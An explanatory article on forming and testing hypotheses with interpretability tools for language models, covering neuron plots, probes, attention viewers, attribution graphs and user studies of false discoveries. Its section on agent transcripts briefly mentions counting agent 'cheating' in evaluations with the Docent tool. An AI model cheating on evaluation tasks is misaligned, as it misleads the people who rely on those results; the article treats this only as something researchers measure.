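# Generating and testing hypotheses with interpretability tools for language models

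## Exploring a model and testing a claim about it

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model turns each word or piece of a word in its input into a long list of numbers, transforms those numbers in a series of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. The rules for these steps come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the predictions are good, so anyone who wants to know the rules has to work them out afterwards. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built tools that display the network's internal numbers. These tools make it easy to form an idea about what some part of the network does, but testing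 that idea takes a different kind of work.

Suppose a researcher runs a few sentences through a language model and watches the value of one of its internal units, number 287. The value is high on "the old harbour", "a bowl of soup" and "her second novel", and low on the verbs in between. All three are noun phrases, meaning a noun together with the words that belong to it, so perhaps unit 287 responds to noun phrases.

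The researcher can now keep looking, by trying longer phrases, pronouns or a newspaper article, or by checking the neighbouring units. The idea may change along the way. Perhaps the unit only responds to words that come soon after "the" or "a". This is exploration, which means looking at a model or its data without a fixed hypothesis, in order to find one. The researcher can instead write the idea down, pick sentences that nobody has looked at yet, and decide which readings would count against the idea before looking at any. This is a test, which means a comparison that the researcher fixes before seeing its data and whose outcome could count against the hypothesis. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which describes an early visual tool, reports a real observation from exploration (selecting a noun phrase brought up almost only other noun phrases) and adds that the tool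 itself could not confirm or deny the hypothesis.

### What the tools display

Here, a neuron is one unit of the model's internal state, and its activation is the number it produces at a given input position. A ten-word sentence therefore gives ten activations for each neuron. The simplest display plots these activations above the words. Researchers often simplify further by choosing a threshold and calling the neuron "on" at or above it and "off" below it. They can choose any threshold, and changing it can make an irregular pattern look clean.

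A tool can also search a large dataset for the inputs that activate the neuron most, called its top-activating examples. If these are all noun phrases, the idea that the neuron responds to noun phrases looks plausible. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research that tries to reverse-engineer networks, reports that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of features. A neuron whose top examples are all noun phrases may therefore respond to something else at lower activations.

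An attention map shows how much weight a model gives to each word when it processes another. The weights for one word add up to one, and tools usually draw them as lines of different thickness or as a shaded grid. On "a bowl of soup", a map might have a thick line from "soup" back to "bowl", which would look like the model assembling the phrase. There are many maps in which to find such a line, since by 2020 a model had more than a hundred attention heads, each with its own map, as Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) pointed out in their tutorial *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites research in which attention patterns turned out to be misleading.

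A salience map colours each input word by its estimated influence on the output. A common estimate is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing that word changed very slightly. Each map covers one prediction and is only as accurate as the estimates it shows. *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* (Wallace, Gardner and Singh, 2020) lists the evaluation of such methods as an open problem in the field.

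A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for noun phrases, a researcher takes text in which linguists have marked the noun phrases, runs it through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the marks from the activations alone. High accuracy suggests that the layer contains information about noun phrases, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

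To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers intervene by deliberately changing an input or the model's internals and observing what else changes. Belinkov and colleagues describe an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who trained a probe to identify singular or plural from a network's state, then slightly changed the state so that the probe identified it more accurately. This had little effect on the network's general predictions but a strong effect on a test of grammatical agreement, so the probe had found something the network used. Results are often less consistent. When Bau and colleagues (2019) changed the activations of selected neurons in a translation model, they turned past tense into present 67% of the time, but succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time with gender and number.

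The last item is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under study. Given "The boy by the boats is smiling" and "The boy by the boats are smiling", a model that has learned agreement should give "is" the higher probability, even though the plural "boats" is right next to it. For neuron 287, one might compare "They like the walk" with "They like to walk", where "walk" is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second. The researcher would need another pair to test whether the neuron responds to noun phrases or to words that follow "the". According to Belinkov and colleagues, minimal pairs work well for grammar but less well for common-sense knowledge, and natural ones can be hard to write.

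### Tukey's two kinds of data analysis

The distinction between exploring and testing comes from statistics, where John Tukey of Princeton University wrote for decades about exploratory and confirmatory data analysis. Tukey (1972), in *Data analysis, computation and mathematics*, described three stages of work: exploratory, rough confirmatory, and "mustering and borrowing strength."

Tukey was reacting against the statistics of the time. He later recalled that analysts were supposed to derive their procedure from a model's assumptions, then treat the "significant" results as established and the rest as zero. His alternative relied on graphs and simple arithmetic, often with no mention of probability. Tukey (1980), in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, called exploration "an attitude, a flexibility, and a reliance on display". He thought that finding the question often mattered more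 than finding the answer, and that ideas came from earlier exploration more often than "from lightning strokes".

This freedom lets in some false findings. In *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a set of three lectures from April 1993, Tukey counted a willingness to notice things that had happened by chance, as well as things that would last, among the marks of exploration. An explorer who refuses ever to be fooled will miss too much. The correction comes later, in "truly confirmatory" work, which Tukey said needs data that the analyst collects, or mines, after formulating the question clearly.

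New data for testing a hypothesis is easy to get in interpretability. A medical researcher has to recruit new patients, whereas someone studying neuron 287 can take another thousand sentences from a corpus in seconds, or set some aside at the start. Examples that a researcher sets aside during exploration and uses only for the test are called held-out data. Tukey accepted that exploration may be all that is possible in some subjects, because nobody can plan the collection of data around a question, but this is rarely true of language models. He also thought that even in a controlled clinical trial, where the main analysis is purely confirmatory, it would often be foolish not to run an exploratory analysis as well, to help plan the next experiment.

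The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) rejects this division in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*. He argues that people associate exploratory analysis with graphs and confirmatory analysis with p-values, but that both are ways of checking a model against data. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work.) He seems right about methods, since a graph of held-out data can refute a hypothesis, and a p-value computed on the sentences that suggested the hypothesis is still exploratory. But his argument doesn't address Tukey's 1993 criterion, which is whether the question or the data came first.

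*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies of explanation tools looked at people exploring without a hypothesis, and few looked at people testing one they already held. It also cites evidence that people rely more on an AI system when they see its recommendation before forming their own hypothesis.

### The loop from exploration to a revised hypothesis

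Belinkov and colleagues taught exploration and testing as parts of one loop. In their example, a researcher "plays" with a model, wonders what the neuron values represent, and forms a hypothesis, such as that the neurons in one layer learn about parts of speech. The researcher then runs a structural or a behavioural test. A structural test examines the model's internals, typically with a probe, while a behavioural test looks only at what the model does with chosen inputs, such as minimal pairs. The conclusion includes a percentage for how well the layer does. The researcher then tests a narrower hypothesis, that neurons 3, 287 and 850 learn about noun phrases.

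Neither behavioural tests nor probes are enough for every claim. A behavioural test shows whether the model got the sentences right but very little about how. A probe can find information inside the model that plays no part in the output. In the study of human language, a theory has to fit both what people do and what happens in their brains, and the tutorial applies the same standard to claims about models.

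Within this loop, the researcher can also run what the tutorial calls "cheap" tests inside the visual tool. Training a probe on just the three selected neurons would be a proper structural test, but it is too slow to repeat for every idea. Selecting another noun phrase and checking whether the same neurons activate takes seconds and can rule out a bad idea.

Visual tools are better at refuting a bad hypothesis than at confirming a good one. Belinkov and colleagues warn that accepting a hypothesis is often impossible "without a full investigation", so a visual tool can often serve only as an additional step in an analysis. For example, one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that neuron 287 switches on for every noun phrase, but a run of successes establishes much less, particularly when the person using the tool chooses which phrase to try next and when to stop.

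Later accounts keep the loop but change its first step. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers first divide the network into components, then propose what each component does, then test the proposal. If the test fails, either the proposal was wrong or the researchers divided the network in the wrong places, and a single neuron may well be the wrong unit. By 2026, language models were carrying out the loop themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) prompts a model to give a "precise, falsifiable hypothesis" about one component, ground it in an earlier observation, and address why any previous hypotheses failed. Because the hypothesis has to fit the earlier observation, that fit cannot count as evidence for it.

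*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common defence of these tools, which is that they suit generating hypotheses because their outputs are not reliable enough to trust fully. The same caution applies to this defence, since it works only if somebody then tests the hypotheses.

### Why the first ten sentences cannot be the test

A small calculation shows how much goes wrong without new data. Suppose we mark whether the last word of each of ten sentences belongs to a noun phrase, which gives ten yes-or-no labels. Suppose also that a layer has 768 neurons, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, and that none of them has anything to do with noun phrases. Each neuron is randomly on or off at each of the ten words, with equal probability.

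A given neuron matches all ten labels with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, which sounds safely rare. But the researcher did not pick a neuron and then check it. The researcher searched all 768 for one that matched. The chance that a single neuron fails to match is 1 − 1/1,024, the chance that all 768 fail is that number multiplied by itself 768 times, and so the chance of finding at least one perfect match is

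1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^768 ≈ 0.53.

More often than not, then, a layer of pure noise contains a flawless "noun-phrase neuron". A researcher who is a little flexible about what counts as a find will do better still:

| What the researcher accepts, among random neurons | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One of 768 matches all ten labels | 53% |
| One of 768 matches all ten, or is the exact opposite | 78% |
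| One of 768 matches any of five different labellings | 98% |
| One of 768 matches at least nine of the ten labels | 99.97% |
| One of 768 matches all labels on twenty sentences | 0.07% |
| The neuron already chosen matches all ten labels on new sentences | 0.1% |

The third row probably describes the most common case in practice. Someone who starts out looking for noun phrases and ends up with "words after an article" or "names of objects" has tried several labellings, often without keeping count. Adding sentences helps a great deal, as the row for twenty shows. Statisticians can correct for the number of neurons searched, but they also need a complete count of everything else the researcher tried, and researchers usually don't have one after exploring freely.

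If the researcher settles on neuron 287 and the labelling before testing them on new sentences, it doesn't matter how many neurons they looked at earlier. The test is a single comparison on one neuron, and a random neuron would pass it only 1 time in 1,024.

Suppose that a true noun-phrase neuron would always match. A search of the layer is then certain to find a match if the layer contains such a neuron, and has a 53% chance of finding one if the layer contains only noise. Finding a match therefore favours a true noun-phrase neuron over noise by less than two to one. A match by the chosen neuron on ten new sentences favours it by 1,024 to one.

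Unlike coin flips, the activations of many neurons rise and fall together, which makes the effective number of separate chances smaller than 768. Searching every layer of a large model makes it far larger. Neurons also respond to real features of text that accompany the one the researcher has in mind. If neuron 287 responds to words that come soon after "the" or "a", it will do well on the new sentences too, because noun phrases there also tend to begin with those words. New data protect against coincidence, but to rule out the article as the explanation, the researcher needs sentences in which noun phrases do not begin with articles.

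## Finding a hypothesis with a visual tool

The first interactive tools for looking inside language models grew out of simple pictures of coloured text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. A recurrent network reads from left to right and carries a memory from each character to the next. The memory is a list of numbers, one for each neuron (the paper calls them cells). To see what a neuron did, Karpathy and colleagues printed a passage and coloured each character by the neuron's activation at that point, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

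Some of the pictures show clearly what a neuron responds to. One neuron's value was high at the start of each line and decayed with every character until the next line break, so it worked as a counter of line length. Another neuron switched on inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, there were neurons for comments, for the brackets after "if", and for how deeply a block of code was indented. The training method could not directly pick up links between characters more than 100 apart, yet the quotation neuron kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters. To explain this, Karpathy and colleagues guessed that such neurons develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

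This exploration produced worthwhile ideas, but somebody had to find those neurons. The largest one-layer network had 512 neurons, and each text came with about 300,000 characters of test data, so a full set of pictures for one text would contain more than 150 million coloured characters.

Even a tiny network's activation plots are hard to interpret. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a network with only 15 neurons to solve arithmetic problems written in words, such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". They plotted all 15 activations for three problems. The first and twelfth neurons changed sharply whenever the problem required a switch from adding to subtracting, but the twelfth had almost no influence on the answer. The tenth might have tracked how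 much of the problem a minus sign applied to. The last responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too. Hupkes and colleagues compared the method to "searching for a needle in a haystack" and noted that it misses any information that several neurons encode jointly.

Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two ways the network might be doing the sums. It could keep a running total, or it could work out each bracket separately and combine the results. The two strategies require the network to store different numbers. After "three" in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the running total is 6, while the current bracket is worth −1. They trained probes to predict each series of numbers from the activations. On 5,000 long sums, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket values. This tested both strategies, because each predicted particular numbers and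 could have failed. The running-total strategy partly failed, because its probe was inaccurate on sums whose brackets nest towards the right.

### LSTMVis

Researchers need a hypothesis before they can use a probe. LSTMVis, a 2016 tool from Strobelt and colleagues, was meant to help them find one faster than they could by scanning coloured text. The tool is named after the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

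An early prototype showed activations as a coloured grid, with neurons in rows and words in columns. It worked poorly for large networks, and it drew attention to neighbouring rows even though the order of the neurons is arbitrary. The final version plots each neuron's activation as a line across the words. Hundreds of overlapping lines are hard to read, so the user filters them by selecting words.

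Suppose the user drags across "a little prince" and sets a threshold, ℓ. The tool highlights the neurons whose activation stays at or above ℓ for all three words. Raising ℓ from 0.3 to 0.6 removes those with weaker activations. The user can also require a neuron to be off at the words just before and after the phrase, which removes neurons that are on for most of the sentence. This step is exploratory. The user may have a guess, perhaps that these neurons are active during noun phrases, but nothing in this step could provide evidence against it.

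The tool then searches the rest of the dataset for passages with a similar pattern. Write h(t, c) for the activation of neuron c at word t, and D for the number of neurons. The selected phrase gives a set S₁ of "on" neurons, and any other passage, running from word a to word b, gives a set

S₂ = { c in 1…D : h(t, c) ≥ ℓ for all t from a to b }.

If the user has asked for neurons that are off before the phrase, S₂ keeps only those that also satisfy h(a − 1, c) < ℓ. The tool ranks passages by the size of the overlap, |S₁ ∩ S₂|. It breaks ties by favouring passages with fewer additional neurons on (a smaller |S₁ ∪ S₂|) and also by passage length. The user sees the top 50.

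For example, let S₁ be {12, 40, 287, 501}. A passage with {12, 40, 287, 333} shares three neurons with it, and so does a passage with {9, 12, 40, 77, 287, 310}. The first ranks higher because its union with S₁ has five members rather than seven. But a high rank doesn't always mean a close resemblance. Passages are ranked first by the number of shared neurons, so one where all four neurons are on along with a hundred others would rank above both.

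Finally, the user can colour the 50 passages with labels from outside the model, such as each word's part of speech. If the selected phrase was a noun phrase and the matches are a mix of different kinds of phrase, the user will probably drop the idea. This step can therefore count against a guess, but it isn't a test, because the user can keep changing ℓ until the matches look tidy, and a list of the 50 best matches leaves out all the noun phrases that lack the pattern.

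Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on a case where they already knew the answer. They invented a language of brackets and digits, in which brackets nest up to four deep and each digit gives the depth at its position. They trained a network with two layers of 300 neurons on this language. When they selected "(4", the tool showed several neurons that were active at depth four, and the matches it found were other passages at that depth. They describe this as a test of the hypothesis that the neurons mainly reflect depth. It is better evidence that the tool can find such a pattern, since earlier research gave strong reason to expect one.

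The second case used newspaper text and a 650-neuron network trained only to predict the next word. Strobelt and colleagues selected the phrase "a very marked improvement" and kept only neurons that turn off at the word "improvement". The tool returned only noun phrases, which began with a variety of words. When they selected "has invited", the start of a verb phrase, it returned mostly verb phrases. These searches could not establish whether the network separates the two kinds of phrase, so they tested this outside the tool. They computed the set of "on" neurons for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a part of the corpus that linguists had labelled. They then plotted these sets using principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces long lists of numbers to a few while keeping as much of their variation as possible. The noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions of the plot.

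The follow-up is stronger evidence than the matches because it includes every labelled phrase, whether or not it fits the hypothesis. But it is still a picture. Strobelt and colleagues don't count how many phrases fall on the wrong side, and they didn't say in advance what outcome would count as failure. The picture also doesn't show what separates the two groups, which could again be the articles at the start of many noun phrases.

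In networks trained on text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single neuron with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Karpathy and colleagues had earlier published pictures of much the same kinds of neurons, so those pictures probably showed the easiest cases. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from pop songs, however, single neurons switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

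### The Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT, a Google tool that begins with a dataset and the model's answers, whereas LSTMVis begins with the network's internals. LIT's screen is divided into modules. A table lists the examples, and a three-dimensional map places similar ones close together. Other modules show the model's predictions, its accuracy on any chosen group, a grid of which answers it confuses with which, and a plot of the examples by score. For a single example, the user can open a salience map or an attention map. The user can also edit an example by hand or have a generator change it automatically, for instance by swapping "great" for "terrible". The modules are linked, so selecting points on the map immediately updates the accuracy table for those points.

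The first case study examines how well a model handles negation. The model is a version of BERT, a Google language model, trained to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Searching the table for "not" finds 56 sentences, and the model classifies all of them correctly. This step is close to a test, because the question came before the data and a low score would have counted against the model. But the sample is small, and the model could still make some errors on new sentences. A model that treated "not" as a sign of a negative review would also do well if most of the 56 reviews were negative.

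The user then explores one of the sentences, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map marks "not" and "ultimate" as important. Such maps may not reflect what the model does, but this one suggests which words to edit. When the user removes "not", the model rates the sentence strongly positive, which is consistent with both a real understanding of negation and the crude rule. Changing "ultimate" to "worst" helps to tell these explanations apart, though only for a single sentence. "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie" contains two words that usually go with bad reviews, but the model rates it mildly positive, which the crude rule would not predict.

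In the second case study, Tenney and colleagues looked for gender bias in a coreference model, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The technician told the customer that she had finished", "she" refers to the technician. The Winogender dataset consists of sentences like this with different pronouns, so it already contains minimal pairs. The researchers selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, and looked at sentences where the pronoun refers to the worker. The model was right 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% of the time with female ones.

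This case study comes closest of the three to a test. Other researchers had built the sentences for this question, and a model without the bias should score about the same on both pronouns. It is still exploratory because a LIT user can look at the plot before deciding whether to set the cutoff at 25% or 30% and which combination of pronoun and answer to report. The group may also be small, since 37.5% could be three sentences out of eight. A planned test would fix the groups beforehand and include jobs held mostly by women, where a stereotype should reverse the gap.

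The third case study is exploratory throughout. The user looks at news summaries written by T5, a Google model that generates text, and picks one with a middling score. It contains a garbled phrase in which the cricketer Alastair Cook is replaced as captain "by former captain". Another module shows that the model gave "by" a probability of 28.7% at that point. The user then retrieves the 25 training examples whose internal representations are closest to this summary's. "Captain" appears in them 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Tenney and colleagues take this as a sign that the training text made the error more likely.

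That may well be right, but the search returns similar examples, so for a story about a captain it will return examples that mention captains. One could test the idea by counting the same words in the neighbours of a cricket summary without the error, or by retraining the model without those 25 examples and seeing whether the phrase goes away.

In Google's announcement of LIT, Wexler and Tenney (2020) write that users can "test local hypotheses and validate them over a dataset". LIT has the features to do this, but the loaded dataset is usually the one in which the user found the hypothesis. The interface could hold only about 10,000 examples at the time, so many users had to leave some data out anyway. They would lose nothing by loading one portion to explore and keeping another unopened for the test.

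### Attention viewers

By the time LIT appeared, most new language models were transformers, which use attention in place of a recurrent memory. BertViz and exBERT, both from 2019, are visual tools for these models. BertViz draws attention weights as lines between words and can show small versions of every attention head's map in one grid. exBERT, built partly by the LSTMVis team, also searches a corpus for words with similar internal representations, much as LSTMVis searched for similar phrases.

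Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) designed their viewer, *NLIZE*, around how researchers already worked. For about seven months they met weekly with two specialists who studied models of inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The specialists usually started with a simple pair, such as "A boy ate an apple" and "A kid ate fruit", replaced a word or two, and watched the prediction. They often printed out the attention weights too. They formed hypotheses after trying several variations of the same example. NLIZE lets users make these edits immediately and also change the attention weights, so they can test a what-if question by intervening on the model within seconds.

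A single attention map shows one head on one input, whereas *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides an overview. A head computes two lists of numbers for each word: a query, used to determine how much the word attends to other words, and a key, used to determine how much other words attend to it. A good match between a query and a key produces a large attention weight. AttentionViz plots the queries and keys of many words together as points, and the user can view all the heads side by side or zoom in on one.

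*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of someone using an attention viewer. It studies heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. While browsing, the researchers saw three patterns in one early-layer head. It attended from the second part of a year to the first (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776"), from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. A PCA plot of the head's activations showed three clusters. The researchers treated the plot as a source of hypotheses "rather than a test", because behaviours can look separate in such a plot without affecting the attention weights.

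Everything the researchers had seen while browsing fitted the idea that the head handles years from 1000 to 1999. They then ran a simple sweep, putting one year after another into a fixed sentence, and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Another head, in a middle layer, was harder to interpret. Its strongest activity involved places and, less often, people and teams. In one example it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. That ruled out the idea that teams attend to their own players. Luger and colleagues began writing sentences with one item that didn't belong, and found that "Europe" attended to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. After this exploration, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities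 was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The rule could have failed this test, since the foreign city would have come first among the five about 20% of the time by chance. But the result covers only one kind of sentence. When Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text to check the rule, many examples didn't clearly fit it, and some had nothing to do with places.

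They also revisited an odd example in a text about Zambia, where the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight to 0.08, as the rule predicts. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so most of the drop came from replacing Ivory Coast at all, and only the further drop from 0.27 to 0.08 was specific to Zambia.

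### Exploration tools in 2025 and 2026

Much of this browsing now happens on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created. It hosts more than five terabytes of activations and explanations for dozens of models with public weights. Many of its pages describe features rather than neurons. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations as a few active features. People or other models then label the features in words. A feature's page shows its top-activating examples, the next words it makes more likely and how often it is active. Users can type in new text to see whether the feature activates. They can search 50 million features and other directions by the wording of their labels or by running a sentence through a model. They can also open features at random to quickly check how typical a striking one is.

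A page depends on the text used to make it as well as on the model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe adding a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The top examples from ordinary Python files made no sense, because the files contained comments and names absent from the model's training data. The examples became readable after the team removed or replaced the unfamiliar words. The team also replaced the usual labelling program, which had produced labels like "snippets of code", with a new one that gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". These repairs were sensible, but they were also choices that made the pages look more meaningful, and the release carries a warning that nobody has fully validated it.

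Other visual tools show the steps behind a single answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public version of its attribution graphs, which partially show how a model reached a particular output. The nodes are features and input words, and the links are estimates of how strongly one affects another. In one example, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a node for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. The software, *circuit-tracer*, treats drawing the graph and intervening on it as separate steps. A user can test the hypothesis by changing the value of the Texas feature and checking whether the answer changes, though this tests it only for this prompt.

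Researchers studying agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using other software, often explore transcripts of what the agents did. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of words and word pieces, and an evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes a tool that summarises, groups and searches these transcripts and "helps users form hypotheses about their agents". A user might, for example, ask for a report on the main reasons why an agent fails. To find out how common a behaviour is, Transluce recommends that the user then turn a vague word like "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a language model can apply to every transcript. The report is exploratory, but the count can serve as a test if the user fixes the procedure first and then applies it to transcripts that were not used to develop it.

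*3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page about Transluce from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Docent showed that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. The page concludes that time-outs caused the drop, rather than weaker performance. The counts make this plausible, but an agent that is stuck on a task also runs out of time. Running both models again with a longer time limit would test the explanation directly.

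### Choosing where to start and what to record

A user can begin with one example and look for more like it, or begin with an overview of the whole model and zoom in. Strobelt and colleagues tried overviews first but gave them up because maps of all the activations and summary statistics revealed few readable patterns in large datasets. Ten years later, HeadVis opens with an overview that plots every attention head in the model. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, brought it to Neuronpedia with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. They show how to pick out one of the 192 heads in a small Qwen model by sorting on an "induction score", which measures how strongly a head attends to what followed the last appearance of the current word. This kind of attention helps a model repeat a long species name correctly.

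Researchers now have measures for a few known behaviours, and sorting an overview by one of these measures quickly finds more heads of that kind. This helps much less with behaviour that nobody has defined yet, and it can miss close relatives of the known kind. For example, one head that Luger and colleagues studied attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", so it matched rhymes rather than repeated words. The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it can miss such a head.

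Starting from an example has the opposite weakness, because what the user sees depends on the example chosen. Earlier work had identified a head that selects the right answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its top-activating examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question, and Luger and colleagues came to think that it has a broader role in repeating relevant content from earlier in the text. An example is the easiest starting point for asking about a behaviour, such as why a model gets a sentence wrong, but working out what a given neuron or head does requires a broad sample of text early on. In either case, it is worth switching to the other view at least once before settling on a hypothesis.

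The choice of display depends on the question too:

| Question | Display to start with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to this phrase? | Activation plot with a threshold, as in LSTMVis | What else they respond to |
| What does this neuron or feature respond to? | Top-activating examples, as on Neuronpedia | Its behaviour at lower activations |
| Where does this head look? | Attention map over many texts, as in HeadVis | Whether the output depends on it |
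| Which words mattered for this prediction? | Salience map, followed by edits to those words | Whether other sentences behave the same way |
| Which kinds of input go wrong? | Accuracy by group, as in LIT | Why they go wrong |
| How did the model reach this answer? | Attribution graph | Whether other prompts take the same route |
| What do agents do over many runs? | Transcript search and grouping, as in Docent | Whether the groups match real causes |

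Several tools keep part of the record of a user's search. An LSTMVis URL contains everything needed to replay a view, and LIT tracks which example each edited sentence came from. According to Transluce, a Docent analysis plan lists each step with its inputs, prompts and outputs. However, users save only the views they think are worth keeping, and any later correction for chance must also count the failed attempts.

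Notes should therefore include the model and layer, the dataset, every threshold tried, roughly how many neurons or heads the user looked at, and each idea the user dropped, with the example that counted against it. They should also list the text the user has already read, since it can't serve as held-out data later. For neuron 287, an entry might read: "Layer 6, threshold 0.5 after trying 0.3 and 0.4. Looked at about 40 neurons. Idea came from 'a bowl of soup'. First guess was names of objects, dropped after 'her anger'. Have read sentences 1 to 200."

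## How often people see patterns that are not there

Careful notes matter partly because people can't reliably tell real patterns from accidental ones by eye. How often people make this mistake is hard to measure with real data, because nobody knows for certain which patterns are real. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) therefore used synthetic data in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*.

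The researchers gave each of 28 university students a dataset of 300 or 1,000 records about either the customers of a fictional shop or people's sleep. The shop data had 12 attributes, such as age and income. The researchers split these at random into six pairs and gave each pair a correlation of random strength, which left the other 60 possible pairs unrelated. The sleep data had ten attributes and five related pairs. The students had up to 15 minutes to explore the data with a tool that drew bar charts and heat maps, and they wrote down any observations they considered reliable.

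The students reported 155 insights that the researchers could score. The researchers checked about 70% of these against the recipe that had generated the data. They tested the rest, such as a claim about the average age in one region, on 100 million more records generated from the same recipe.

In 119 of the insights, a student said a pattern existed, and 91 of these were false. In the other 36, a student said there was no pattern, and only one was false. The average student was right 37.5% of the time, and students who said they knew more statistics did no better.

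These figures depend partly on how the data was generated. Because most pairs of attributes were unrelated, a claim that two of them were related was likely to be false, and a claim that they were unrelated was likely to be true. With more real relationships in the data, the same habits would have produced fewer errors. Zgraggen and colleagues warn that the rate may vary greatly between users, tools and datasets.

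They then turned each insight into a statistical test and compared several ways of checking it:

| Check on the students' insights | Average share of accepted patterns that were false |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Test on the data the student had explored | 11% |
| The same test, also counting comparisons the student made but did not report | 6% |
| Test on newly generated data | 5% |

Most of the false insights failed an ordinary test even on the data that had suggested them, so the students had mainly been reading too much into small differences. The remaining 11% is still about twice the 5% that the tests were meant to allow. Some chance patterns are strong enough to pass a test on the data that suggested them. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues give an example from their own online survey, in which people who go to saunas were more likely to know that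 the database researcher Mike Stonebraker is not a character in "The Simpsons".

Counting the unreported comparisons took a lot of work. The researchers replayed each session with the student, using eye-tracking to see which parts of the charts the student had compared. They found 620 comparisons that students had made but not reported, four for every reported insight. Testing on new data worked about as well without this work, which is a good reason to prefer it for language models, where new data are easy to get.

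A false insight can also misdirect the rest of a search. One student wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and spent the remaining time looking for what affects how fast people fall asleep.

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and insights* that the size of the problem probably also depends on people's incentives and on how charts represent uncertainty. In their study, showing uncertainty could lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for the number of comparisons. A typical activation plot shows one value per word, but not how much that value would vary across similar sentences.

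### Misreading interpretability displays

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two popular tools, InterpretML and SHAP. Both tools show how much each column of a table contributes to a model's prediction, much as a salience map does for words. The model in the study used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

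The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through a set of questions. They had built four flaws into the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at 38 in the age plot. Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one of the 11 noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

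Across the four flaws, participants noticed a problem in 11 of 44 chances, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They did much better, at 18 of 22, on two questions that nearly asked for doubts, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. So they could be critical, but the displays did little to prompt it. Their average confidence that they understood the displays was 5.6 out of 7.

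Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled explanations, which showed the features that mattered least to the model as the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the researchers found no difference in their confidence in the explanations, in how ready they thought the model was for use, or in how often they voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not.

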